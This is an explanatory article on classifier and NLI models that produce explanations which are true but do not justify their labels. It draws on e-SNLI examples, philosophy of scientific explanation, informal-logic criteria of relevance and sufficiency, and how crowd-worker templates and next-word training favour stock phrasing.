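# True but Irrelevant Explanations: When a Model's Stated Reason Does Not Justify Its Label

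## What is a true explanation that does not justify its label?

A text classifier assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Many classifiers, from the small neural networks of 2018 to today's large language models, can also write a sentence or two explaining the label. Sometimes the explanation is false, and sometimes it is true but doesn't justify the label for that text. A true explanation that doesn't justify the label is easy to miss because a reader who checks whether it is true finds nothing wrong.

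*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a true explanation that does not justify its label. The paper's model received two sentences and had to decide whether the first establishes the second, rules it out or leaves it open. The first describes three young men in hoods standing in the middle of a quiet street, facing the camera. The second says that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The model answered "neutral", meaning open, and explained that being in the middle of a street "doesn't mean they are posing for a picture". That is true, but the explanation leaves out "facing the camera", the one detail that suggests a pose. Human annotators had decided that the second sentence does follow from the first. Camburu and colleagues called the explanation correct in itself but scored it 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

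### The task and its three labels

The task in this example is natural language inference, or NLI (older papers call it recognising textual entailment). A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise entails the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise contradicts it, and neutral if neither holds. The hooded men come from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write three new captions. The instructions took "Two dogs are running through a field" as the premise and gave one hypothesis for each label:

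- **Entailment:** "There are animals outdoors." This is definitely true of the photo.
- **Neutral:** "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This might be true.
- **Contradiction:** "The pets are sitting on a couch." This is definitely false, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once.

The workers could draw on the caption and on what they knew about the world, so entailment here depends more on common sense than on strict logic, and people do not always agree about common sense. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the test pairs, four more people each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the reference (or "gold") label. About 98% of these pairs reached a majority, but all five people agreed on only 58%. Agreement corrected for chance was lowest for neutral, at 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

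The gold label for the hooded men is therefore open to argument. A man can face a camera without posing for it. Another model in the same paper also answered "neutral", with an explanation that mentioned the camera and made roughly this point. That explanation also described the hoods as camouflage, and it too scored 0. A reader might still prefer that model's answer to the annotators' label. But even if "neutral" were the right label, the explanation about the street would not justify it, because it doesn't address the camera.

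### Explanations in free text

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and sorted the explanations into three forms. A highlight marks words in the input. A structured explanation follows a set format, such as a chain of facts. A free-text explanation is a justification in ordinary language, not limited to the words of the input. From here on, "explanation" means a free-text explanation. In one of their examples, the premise describes a race dog running on a track, and the hypothesis describes him running around his yard. The label is contradiction, and the explanation is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard.

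Neither sentence in the pair contains that fact about race tracks and yards. Free-text explanations are appealing mainly because they can supply such missing links, which highlights can't do because they only mark parts of the input. But the same freedom means a free-text explanation can state a truth that has no bearing on the pair.

The dataset e-SNLI adds human explanations of this sort to SNLI. Camburu and colleagues collected one for every training pair and three for every validation and test pair. The explanations came from 6,325 crowd workers, who saw the label and wrote why it held. One worker, given a premise in which an adult holds a stick and a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed, wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Models trained on these explanations learn to produce similar ones for new pairs.

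In her doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) counts an explanation as correct only if it argues correctly for the true label of that particular pair, so being true is not enough. For neutral and contradiction, one good argument is enough, but an entailment explanation has to cover every part of the hypothesis that needs support, with partial credit if it covers some. A third model correctly labelled the hooded men as entailment and explained that "three young men are people". This is true and relevant to the label, since the hypothesis mentions people, but it doesn't mention posing. It scored 0.33 because it gave only one of the three required reasons.

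### Predicting first or explaining first

These models came in two designs, which differ in whether the label or the explanation comes first. In the predict-then-explain design, a network turns the premise and hypothesis into a list of numbers, and a classifier picks the label from those numbers. A text generator then writes the explanation from the same numbers, with the label supplied as its first word. That word is the gold label during training, but in use it is the label the classifier picked, even if that label is wrong. The generator therefore always writes in support of a label that has already been chosen. A model of this design produced the sentence about the street.

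The explain-then-predict design reverses the steps. One network writes an explanation from the pair, and a second, separately trained network picks a label from that explanation alone. If the explanation omits the camera, the camera cannot affect the label. The design depends on explanations whose wording reveals the label, as most in e-SNLI do. Camburu and colleagues point out that this need not hold in general. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "a woman is in the park" entails "a person is in the park" and why it contradicts "no person is in the park." On the SNLI test set, the predict-then-explain model got 83.96% of labels right, and the two explain-then-predict versions got 81.59% and 81.71%.

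Current models usually write the label and the explanation in a single response, so changing the prompt is enough to change their order. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) note that recent models which handle both images and text increasingly put the reason first. To test the effect of order, they changed only the order. One of their datasets is a version of e-SNLI in which an image replaces the premise. On its contradiction items, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-VL had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 79.2 out of 100 when it explained first and 52.1 when it answered first. The two orders produced the same label on only 58.1% of these items. After they trained the model further on explanations in both orders, the scores were 87.4 and 88.4, and the labels matched on 93.5%.

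On text alone, answering first can work better. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, a 2025 paper, compared the two orders in GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Where the order made a significant difference to GPT-4's labels, answering first mostly gave better results. The order made no significant difference for Gemini 1.5. So the order can change the label, but more accurate labels are not evidence that the accompanying reasons support them. In the example of the hooded men, models of both designs went wrong.

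### The transfer test

The failure first showed up as a pattern when Camburu and colleagues took their predict-then-explain model, trained on SNLI, and ran it without further training on two other NLI datasets, SICK-E and MultiNLI. SICK-E has short sentences, many of them from image captions, much like SNLI's. MultiNLI differs more from SNLI. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), its premises come from nine sources of written and spoken American English and vary in style and formality.

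The authors read the model's first 100 explanations on each dataset and graded those that came with a correct label. Of these explanations, 30.64% were correct on SICK-E and 1.92% on MultiNLI. The same model's figure on SNLI's own test pairs was 34.68%, so the percentage fell slightly on SICK-E but almost to zero on MultiNLI.

Average label accuracy was slightly higher on MultiNLI (57.16%) than on SICK-E (53.54%), even though the MultiNLI explanations were far worse. Ranking the two datasets by label accuracy alone would therefore have given the wrong order for explanation quality.

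These samples are small. At such accuracies, a hundred pairs leave between fifty and sixty explanations to grade, and 1.92% is one good explanation out of 52. The authors also graded their own model. The exact percentages should not carry much weight, but the gap between the datasets is too wide for sample size to explain.

Camburu et al. noticed that on SICK-E even the wrong explanations were generally valid statements on the right topic, while on MultiNLI they were generally nonsense or off-topic. They find the difference unsurprising, because SICK-E is simpler than MultiNLI and closer to SNLI. That seems right but incomplete. On familiar material, the model could still produce true sentences about the people and things in a caption, but it failed to connect them to the label. Their description of the wrong explanations was an impression formed while grading, and they did not count the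 cases, so the test doesn't show what share of the SICK-E failures were true statements.

### False, off-topic, or true and no help

The wrong explanations in these experiments went wrong in different ways, and a reader has to do different things to catch them.

A false explanation gets the world or the input wrong. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis describes a man eating a sandwich. A model correctly answered "contradiction" but explained that "One can not be looking and eating simultaneously." This is false whatever the premise says, because people can look at things while they eat. Zhao and Vydiswaran (2020), in *LIREx*, show that a generator easily produces such explanations when it is given a label that does not fit. In their example, the premise describes a man playing the drums, and the hypothesis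 says he is playing a musical instrument. Given the correct label, entailment, the generator explained that drums are a musical instrument, but given "contradiction" it produced "A man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument." They observe that a generator tends to produce negations when it receives the label "contradiction" and expressions of doubt when it receives "neutral", whether or not the result is plausible.

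An off-topic explanation is about something other than the sentence pair. A reader can detect one without any knowledge of the world by checking whether it mentions the same things as the two sentences. The camouflage in the hooded men example is a mild case, and the MultiNLI explanations were often much further off topic.

A true explanation that does not justify its label passes both checks. The sentence about the street is true, and it describes the right men in the right street. To find the fault, a reader has to reread the whole premise and ask whether the explanation, together with the input and ordinary knowledge, is enough to establish the label. The explanation can be irrelevant, as standing in a street is to whether the men are posing, or relevant but insufficient, like the remark that young men are people.

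Later studies asked judges directly whether an explanation justifies its label. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (Yang, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) repeated the transfer exercise on a much larger scale, with 19 datasets, and had people grade explanations on three of them, including SICK. The graders saw the pair, the gold label and the explanation, and answered this question. They then selected the explanation's shortcomings from a list: it made no sense, gave insufficient justification, was irrelevant to the task, merely repeated one of the sentences, or contained content absent from the premise. Several of these can apply to a true explanation. In *EVADE* (2025), language models do the grading, scoring from 0 to 1 how far each explanation justifies its label on the given pair.

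A true but irrelevant explanation misleads readers who check whether it is true without reading the premise and hypothesis. e-SNLI-style explanations make this tempting, because the annotators were asked to write sentences that make sense on their own. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive but not reflect the process that produced the model's decision, and that this can give users unjustified confidence. In the hooded men example, a reader can find the fault without access to that process, because the camera is in the premise. Someone who reads only the explanation will agree that standing in a street is not posing, and so will accept "neutral".

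## What makes a reason relevant to one particular input?

Whether an explanation is relevant depends on the input and the label. Anyone can check whether "A woman is a person" is true without knowing which text a model was classifying or which label it chose, but checking whether the sentence is relevant requires knowing both. If either changes, the sentence can stop being a reason for the label even though it is still true.

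With the premise "A woman is in the park", Camburu and colleagues used the explanation "A woman is a person" to justify entailment for one hypothesis and contradiction for another. Together with the premise, the explanation implies that a person is in the park, which matches one hypothesis and contradicts the other. If the hypothesis were instead that a woman is walking her dog in the park, the label would be neutral. The explanation would still be true but irrelevant, because the open question is whether she is walking a dog.

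Camburu and colleagues add that a writer could word the contradiction differently, for example by saying that the park cannot be without people if a woman is in it. Someone who has not seen the pair could infer the label from that version, but it isn't a better reason, because it still depends on women being people.

Textbooks on argument treat relevance in the same way. One from the CAUL OER Collective, a publisher of open textbooks, points out that a statement is relevant only in relation to some conclusion. Its example is a student who tells a lecturer how badly they need an A. The need may be real, but it is no reason to think the student deserves the grade.

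### Five conditions, tried on one pair

One e-SNLI pair has the premise "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the hypothesis "A man is touching a truck." The label is entailment. The closest alternative is neutral, because a man can lean over a truck without touching it. A full justification needs to show both that a pickup truck is a truck and that someone leaning over one would ordinarily be resting against it. Each of the five explanations below falls short in a different way.

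| Candidate explanation | First condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can get close to a truck without touching it." | True of the world | People walk past trucks without touching them. |
| "The man is sitting on the truck, so he is touching it." | True of the input | In the premise he is leaning over it. |
| "The man is wearing an orange vest." | Relevant | The vest has no bearing on whether he touches the truck. |
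| "A pickup truck is a truck." | Sufficient | This covers the truck but not the touching. |
| "A man leaning over a truck is close enough to touch it." | Contrastive | Being within reach fits neutral as well as entailment. |

The two false explanations are still relevant, because each would justify the label if it were true. The label would follow if nobody could get close to a truck without touching it, or if the man were sitting on the truck.

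Relevance and sufficiency are harder to distinguish. Normally, a sentence with no bearing on the label can't be enough to determine it, so the statement about the vest would fail both conditions. But an explanation counts as sufficient if it determines the label together with the input and common knowledge. Here the input and common knowledge already determine the label by themselves, so any true statement counts as sufficient, including the one about the vest. Sufficiency is therefore too easy to meet unless the explanation must also help determine the label.

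How much a reason must cover depends on the label. In another e-SNLI pair, a woman stands behind a laughing child in a swing, and the hypothesis is that a young mother is playing with her daughter. The label is neutral, and the annotator wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Either half would have been enough, since one gap keeps the hypothesis from following. The truck pair is an entailment, so the whole hypothesis needs support, and "A pickup truck is a truck" does not support the part about touching.

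Under the contrastive condition, an explanation must show why the input has this label and not the next most likely one. For NLI, this isn't really separate from sufficiency, because the three labels exclude one another and an explanation that settled entailment would also rule out neutral. Strictly speaking, then, the fifth sentence in the table is insufficient too. Considering the rival label is still useful because it shows what the explanation fails to rule out. The fifth sentence rules out contradiction, which hardly anyone would have chosen, but not neutral.

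When labels overlap, a reason can justify one label without favoring it over the others, so contrast becomes a separate condition. Suppose a classifier has to file each news story under either "sport" or "football". The reason "The story reports a match between two teams" justifies "sport" but gives no grounds for preferring it to "football".

The annotator's own explanation for the truck pair was "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." It identifies the right link but gives a reader who doubts that link no reason to accept it.

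### Hexed salt and birth control pills

Philosophers of science encountered true but irrelevant explanations decades before anyone trained a model to write them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern debate to the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel set out most influentially. On this model, explaining an event means deducing it from true premises that include a general law. In one of Hempel's examples, a crystal of rock salt turns a flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. The explanation has the form "all F are G, x is F, so x is G."

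Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, collected arguments that have this form and explain nothing. One, which he credits to Henry Kyburg, is that a sample of table salt dissolves in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all table salt under such a spell dissolves in water. In Salmon's own example, John Jones avoided pregnancy last year because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who regularly takes them avoids pregnancy. The generalisations are true, Jones did take the pills, and the conclusions follow. But salt dissolves without a spell, and men do not get pregnant with or without the pills.

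Salmon's diagnosis is about probability. Write G for the outcome, F for the fact that someone offers as its explanation, and B for what is known beforehand (that the sample is table salt, say, or that Jones is a man). In the defective cases

P(G | F and B) = P(G | B),

so learning F leaves the outcome exactly as likely as it was. Salmon proposed, as a first approximation, that an explanation must make the outcome substantially more probable than it was before. He did not regard this as fully accurate. He thought the rise in probability was a by-product of something more fundamental.

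He also remarks that Jones's pills may do much to explain his wife's pregnancy. As with "A woman is a person", the same true fact is irrelevant to one conclusion but informative for another.

A hexed explanation for the truck pair is easy to build: "The man is wearing an orange vest, and every man in an orange vest who leans against a truck is touching it." If he is leaning against the truck, the explanation is true and general, and the hypothesis follows from it. But the vest is as irrelevant as the spell, because the argument is just as good without it.

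The spell and the vest are obviously irrelevant, but in other cases relevance is a factual question, and sometimes an open one. Salmon's list includes a man who recovers from a cold within a week of taking vitamin C, as almost everyone who takes it does. A reader has to know that colds clear up just as fast without the vitamin to see that it is irrelevant. Salmon also considers a similar claim about psychoanalysis and neurotic symptoms, but he says he does not know how many patients would have recovered untreated, and so cannot tell whether the explanation has any value.

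People usually ask for an explanation once they know that an event has happened, and no further fact can make a known event more probable. Salmon's probability condition therefore measures the prior probability against evidence that contains neither the outcome nor its explanation. Labels raise the same difficulty. A careful reader can often work out the label of a sentence pair from the input, and then even an excellent explanation adds nothing to that reader's confidence. The comparison only makes sense for a reader who has not yet connected the input to the label. Later researchers have tried to measure what an explanation adds by using a trained predictor as that reader.

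The analogy is limited because Hempel and Salmon wanted to know why events happen, while an explanation of an NLI label gives grounds for believing that the label is right. Such an explanation is closer to an everyday argument than to a law of chemistry.

### Acceptable, relevant and sufficient

Informal logic is the study of arguments as people actually make them. In their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair proposed three criteria for a good argument, which many later systems adopted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* defines premises as acceptable if they are true or otherwise reasonable, relevant if they give the conclusion any support at all, and sufficient if they give it enough support to warrant accepting it. These criteria are close to the three parts of justifying a label. Blair later concluded, in *Relevance, Acceptability,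 and Sufficiency Today*, that the criteria still have a place, but in much-modified roles.

Requiring support "of any amount" is a weak test, and it leaves out reasons that count against a conclusion. "A man can lean over a truck without touching it" bears on whether the truck pair is an entailment, but it supports neutral. David Hitchcock's *Postscript (on evaluation of reasoning)* includes such reasons, because it counts a premise as relevant if it can combine with other information to justify or refute the conclusion, and if the combination needs it. The vest is irrelevant because the combination does not need it. "A woman is a person" is relevant, although on its own it proves nothing about parks. Under this definition, a model can give a true and relevant explanation that undermines its own label.

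Reitan (2024), in *Relevance in Arguments*, separates an argument's data, the facts it cites, from its warrant, the general rule that justifies the step from those facts to the conclusion. Both terms come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A warrant has to be sound and also has to apply to the case at hand. Reitan's example is a statistical method that is mathematically sound but unsuited to the data being analyzed.

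The explanation for the example of the hooded men in the street has the same fault. It relies on the rule that standing in a street does not mean posing for a picture. The rule is sound, and it would justify "neutral" if the premise included no other relevant details. But the men in the premise are also facing a camera, and the rule doesn't help a reader decide whether that changes the answer.

Reitan doubts that one definition of relevance can cover every kind of argument, because facts support conclusions differently in logical proofs, statistical inferences and analogies. NLI explanations use several kinds of link between fact and conclusion. "A pickup truck is a truck" depends on the meaning of words, while the link between leaning and touching depends on how people usually behave. Whether a judge accepts the second kind of link depends on whether they require strict proof or only what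 is usually true.

Nearly every argument also leaves something unsaid, and the usual advice is to be charitable and supply whatever makes the argument most credible. This charity can go too far with generated explanations. A reader could defend the vest as a reason by suggesting that men in orange vests are often roadside mechanics, and that mechanics handle the vehicles they lean over. The vest would then be weak evidence of touching, which makes it relevant but far from sufficient. Whether a reason is irrelevant or just very weak therefore depends on how much the reader is willing to add, but the model has not explained the connection if the reader has to supply all of it.

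Some researchers use "relevant" more loosely. *Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) looks for explanations that are both relevant and novel. An explanation is relevant if it is tied to the people, things and events in the two sentences, and novel if it adds something the sentences leave out. "Orange vests make people easier to see" seems to meet both criteria, because it mentions the vest and adds a true fact, but it has no bearing on whether the man is touching the truck.

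### Fitting the class and fitting the image

Researchers who worked on explaining image classifiers drew a similar distinction two years before e-SNLI. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a network to write sentences about photographs of 200 North American bird species. They separate three kinds of sentence:

- A **description** fits the image. A sentence about a large, white-necked bird with a black back, sitting on the water, is true of a photograph of a western grebe, but it would do equally well for a Laysan albatross.
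- A **definition** fits the class. Downy woodpeckers often have a red spot on the head, but one of the woodpeckers in the test photographs shows no such spot.
- An **explanation** fits both. It mentions the grebe's red eye, which is visible in the photograph and sets the bird apart from the albatross.

To generate explanations, they combined two training signals. One taught the network to reproduce human descriptions, given the image and the species. The other rewarded a sentence according to how confidently a separate classifier could identify the right species from the sentence alone. The reward applied to whole sentences because it often takes a combination of features to distinguish a species. For example, many birds are black and several have red eyes, but an all-black bird with a bright red eye is a bronzed cowbird.

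The full system did best on every measure. When the researchers compared its sentences with human descriptions of all 200 species, the correct species ranked 13th on average. It ranked 16th for a network that saw only the species name and 24th for one that saw only the image. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five systems on 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank. The full system averaged 2.78, the name-only network 2.92 and the image-only network 3.11. These gaps are small for two judges, so the evidence that this training achieves the distinction is weaker than the case for the distinction itself.

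One of the automatic scores also did not reliably measure how well a sentence fitted its image. It was meant to do so by comparing the sentence with human descriptions of the image, but the network that never saw the image scored slightly higher (43.8) than the network that saw only the image (42.0). Typical facts about a species are often true of a given bird, so a sentence can match the photograph by luck.

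The label can also make an explanation describe the image less accurately. When the researchers gave their network a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured species, it described colours that were not in the photograph.

A writer can list the visible marks of a bird species, such as a red eye. Neutral sentence pairs share no such marks, because each pair is neutral due to a gap between its own two sentences. Almost the only thing that fits neutral pairs in general is wording such as "we do not know that". Rewarding an NLI model for explanations that reveal their class might therefore teach it to use such wording more, without teaching it to find the gap.

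In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) ask for the same two qualities in models that answer questions about images, and call them visual fidelity and contrastiveness. In their example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows and wrongly answers "noon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its peak. The clock is in the photograph, but the explanation leaves out the time on it, which is the one detail that would settle the question.

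GPT-4o scores fidelity by turning the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, then checking the image to answer them. Only half of the details in the noon explanation matched the image. To score contrastiveness, He and colleagues hide any mention of the possible answers in the explanation. An NLI model then estimates how strongly the remaining text entails each answer, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total. The noon explanation entailed "noon" with probability 0.98, but it also entailed "afternoon", the correct answer, with probability 0.72, so its score was only 0.57. The same explanation received between 0.88 and 1.00 on three older scores that ignore the image.

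The two scores also helped people who could not see the image judge whether a model's answer was right. When participants saw the product of the scores beside the explanation, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often.

Contrastiveness, however, requires a sensible list of alternatives. On multiple-choice questions about everyday images, the average score was 0.258 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The difference disappeared on questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, where a language model had to generate the alternatives because none were provided. NLI is an easy case because the alternatives are always the other two labels.

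### Moving the sentence and changing the fact

Two informal tests help a reader who suspects that a true explanation is irrelevant, and neither needs any equipment. Both can mislead.

The swap test moves the explanation to another input with the same label. If it fits equally well there, it was not specific to the first input. "The hypothesis leaves out some details of the premise" would do for a great many entailment pairs, so it says little about any one of them. (Researchers have run swaps of this kind on trained classifiers, to see whether the classifiers depend on what explanations say or on how they say it.)

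A good reason can also fit more than one input. "A woman is a person" is the right reason for every pair in which the premise mentions a woman and the hypothesis requires a person. The instructions for e-SNLI even encouraged such sentences. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women" because the first makes sense without the pair. It would also work for any other pair whose hypothesis depends on the people knitting being women. The swap is more revealing if the second input has the same label but needs a different link. The remark about details would fit the truck pair as well, but "A woman is a person" would not.

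A bad explanation can also pass the test. "The man is wearing an orange vest" fits hardly any other pair in the dataset, so it looks specific. But it only describes the input, like the sentence about the grebe's white neck.

The change test alters the fact that an explanation cites and checks whether the label should change. It shows that the man's vest is irrelevant, because he would still be touching the truck if the vest were blue. If the pickup truck were a bicycle, the label would no longer hold, so "A pickup truck is a truck" is relevant, though the test can't show that it is insufficient. Moving the hooded men from the street to a field would make no difference to whether they are posing, but turning them away from the camera would. The test depends on what the right label would be after the change, while what the model would actually answer bears on whether the explanation is faithful.

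A general truth such as "women are people" cannot be made false, so the reader changes the part of the input it applies to. If the input puts a dog in the park instead of a woman, it no longer entails that a person is there or contradicts the claim that there are no people in the park. Both labels become neutral, so "women are people" was relevant to both.

The change test fails when an input has more than one good reason for its label. If the premise in the swing pair said that the person behind the child was a mother, "woman does not imply mother" would no longer apply, but the label would still be neutral because the child might not be hers. If the premise said that she was the child's own mother, the label would probably still be neutral, because the hypothesis calls her young and the premise doesn't give her age. By the change test, neither of the annotator's reasons is relevant, although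 each was enough to justify the label on the original pair.

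## Why do models write "just because … doesn't mean …"?

The explanation of the hooded men began with "Just because". English speakers use the pattern "Just because X doesn't mean Y" to stop a listener from drawing a conclusion. *Justbecausedoesntmean Construction* (Sailer, 2009) summarises Emily Bender and Andreas Kathol's 2001 analysis of it. One of their examples is "Just because we live in Berkeley doesn't mean we're left-wing radicals." In what linguists call inference denial, the speaker concedes that they live in Berkeley but denies that anyone can infer from this that they are left-wing radicals.

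"Because we live in Berkeley, we aren't radicals" presents living in Berkeley as the cause of not being radical. If the sentence starts with "just because", the negation can apply to the inference instead, so the speaker denies that living in Berkeley implies being radical. Wang and Wu found in *A corpus-based analysis of the concessive construction* that speakers can replace "just" with "simply" and "mean" with other verbs of inference.

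Speakers who say "just because X doesn't mean Y" usually take X for granted. Calude and Delahunty (2020), in *Just because Constructions in Spoken and Written New Zealand English*, examined 90 uses of "just because" and judged that X was taken for granted in 80 of them. They disagree with Bender and Kathol about whether the "just because" clause can be the subject of its sentence, but the phrase is used to deny an inference either way.

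Someone who says "just because X doesn't mean Y" accepts X but denies that Y follows from it. This is very close to what "neutral" means in NLI, where the premise is given and the hypothesis may or may not be true. The match isn't exact, because in conversation the phrase often implies that Y is false, and a neutral label doesn't. *推量を表す because について*, a Japanese paper on uses of "because", lists "not Y" as an implicature, something the speaker suggests without stating it.

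The other, more important mismatch is that the denial is also true of contradiction pairs, because a hypothesis that contradicts its premise doesn't follow from it. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) gives an example. The premise describes a child reaching up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball, and the label is contradiction. NILE's generator for "neutral" explanations produced one saying that just because the child reaches for the propeller "does not mean the child is playing with a ball." That is true, but it doesn't justify "neutral", because it doesn't show that the child might be playing with a ball.

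SNLI has about equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs. If X is the whole premise and Y is the whole hypothesis, "just because X doesn't mean Y" is true of the neutral and contradiction pairs, which are roughly two thirds of the dataset. It can also be true of entailment pairs if X is only part of the premise. For example, standing in a street doesn't mean posing for a picture, even if the rest of the premise shows that the men are posing.

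### Two ways to fill the same frame

What goes into the slots decides whether the phrase gives a reason. Another pair from Kumar and Talukdar has the premise "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages." The hypothesis is that the sisters are hugging goodbye with their packages after just eating lunch. The label is neutral. Here are two ways to fill the frame for this pair:

- **With the whole sentences:** "Just because two women are embracing while holding to-go packages doesn't mean the sisters are hugging goodbye with their packages after just eating lunch."
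- **With the words where the inference breaks:** "Just because two women embrace doesn't mean they are sisters."

Anyone who knew the label could write the long version by copying both sentences, without understanding either. It states only that the hypothesis doesn't follow, without explaining why. The short version identifies a gap, and one gap is enough to rule out entailment. It also relies on every reader knowing that women who embrace may well be sisters, which rules out contradiction. The sentence about the propeller has no such shared knowledge to support it.

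People who grade explanations do not always apply this distinction. In one e-SNLI pair labeled neutral, the premise is that three firefighters come out of a subway station, and the hypothesis is that they are putting out a fire inside one. A model explained that three firemen "putting out of a subway station" need not be fighting a fire. Camburu and colleagues scored this 0, but remarked that it was one word away from being correct. With "coming" in place of "putting", it would have explained why the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Another model wrote that the firefighters "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station" and scored 1, although this only restates the neutral label.

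### What the crowd workers wrote

Models learned these phrases from the workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a sentence with them. They had to use at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, and add other words to connect them. A browser check blocked answers that had fewer than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis.

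The rules for highlighting depended on the label, and so did the list of stock phrases that Camburu and colleagues wanted to remove. In the examples below, P stands for the entire premise and H for the entire hypothesis.

| Label | Required highlights | Some of the listed templates |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise | "P implies H"; "If P then H"; "P is a rephrasing of H" |
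| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only | "Just because P doesn't mean H"; "The fact that P does not imply H" |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence | "It can either be P or H"; "In sentence 1 P while in sentence 2 H" |

For neutral pairs, workers could mark words only in the hypothesis. This rule was meant to stress that the hypothesis goes beyond the premise, and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. It may also have encouraged the stock phrase, because a worker who has marked "sisters" can finish quickly by writing that something "doesn't mean they are sisters". This is only a plausible guess, since nobody tested it by changing the rule. Repetition probably contributed too, since the average worker wrote 860 explanations, and Camburu and colleagues note that workers had an incentive to keep their answers short.

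To find the stock answers, they filled each template with the premise and hypothesis of a pair and compared the result with the worker's explanation. They rejected an explanation if its edit distance from any filled template was below 10. Edit distance is the number of small changes (insertions, deletions and substitutions) needed to turn one text into another. The filter caught 11% of the dataset, and workers rewrote those explanations.

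Camburu and colleagues still found an error rate of 9.62% in a random sample of 1,000 explanations, with partial credit for incomplete answers. The rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. The standard was easier to meet for neutral explanations, which only had to identify one gap. Kumar and Talukdar later dropped every training example whose explanation contained the complete premise or hypothesis, which removed more than 17,000 examples, about 3% of the training set.

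Both filters check for whole sentences in the template's slots, so a "just because" explanation would pass if the worker had shortened the premise. The model's sentence about the hooded men would also have passed, because it leaves out the hoods and the camera and therefore differs from the filled template by far more than ten edits. A stricter filter that removed every "just because" would also have removed good explanations, like the one about the sisters.

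### A task that banned stock phrases

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to keep stock phrases out of the explanations they collected for a later competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 4*. They gave workers a sensible statement, such as "John put a turkey into a fridge", and a nonsensical one, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge", and asked them to write why the second makes no sense. The instructions told workers not to simply add "not" or "can't" to the statement, and not to use patterns like "XXX is not for YYY". Two of the organisers checked the answers and rejected those that clearly broke the rules. One reason they kept was "An elephant is much bigger than a fridge."

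Crowd workers scored computer-written reasons on the same principle. They gave 0 to a reason that was incomprehensible or unrelated, 1 to one that only negated or paraphrased the statement, and 3 to a solid explanation. "John can't put an elephant into the fridge" would normally get 1, even though it is true. The best of 17 systems averaged 2.10, compared with 2.58 for reasons written by people.

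Negation remained common in the human reasons. Leaving aside function words such as "the" and "is", "not" was the most frequent word in the reference reasons, but it was not among the five most frequent in the statements they explained. A good reason can contain a negation, as in "Most of the fridges aren't large enough to contain an elephant", so this doesn't mean the rules failed. Nobody collected reasons for the same statements without the rules, so we can't tell how many stock phrases the rules prevented.

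Another part of the competition tested relevance directly. Systems had to choose the right reason from three, and the organisers asked workers to make the wrong options sensible and on topic. One wrong option for the elephant was "An elephant cannot eat a fridge", which is true but has nothing to do with whether an elephant fits inside one. The best system chose correctly 95.0% of the time, and people 97.8%. However, words such as "not" and "cannot" were about three times as common in the right options as in the wrong ones in the training data, and about 40% more common in the development and test data. Wang and colleagues suspect that these words made the choice easier, so the high score may overstate how well the systems recognised relevance.

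They also found that a standard automatic score barely penalized restatement. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a generated text shares with human references. Copying the nonsensical statement as its own explanation scored 17.23, enough for fourth place. BLEU was also a poor guide to correctness on e-SNLI, where the predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 and a human annotator 22.51 against the same references, although only about a third of the model's explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and graded explanations by hand.

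### Why next-word training favours the frame

A generator learns from the human explanations one word at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word the annotator actually wrote. For an explanation with words w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, training minimises

L = −Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, pair, label).

The loss sums over all the words and weights them equally. "Doesn't mean" occurs in explanations of many different pairs, while "sisters" occurs in few. Learning when to write "doesn't mean" therefore lowers the loss on many examples and is much easier than learning which facts about embraces and families matter.

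The formula doesn't measure whether the finished sentence justifies the label. The firefighter explanation had one wrong word in about twenty, so most of its words were what an annotator might have written, but the wrong word kept it from justifying the label. A harmless synonym would have received the same penalty if the model had given it the same probability.

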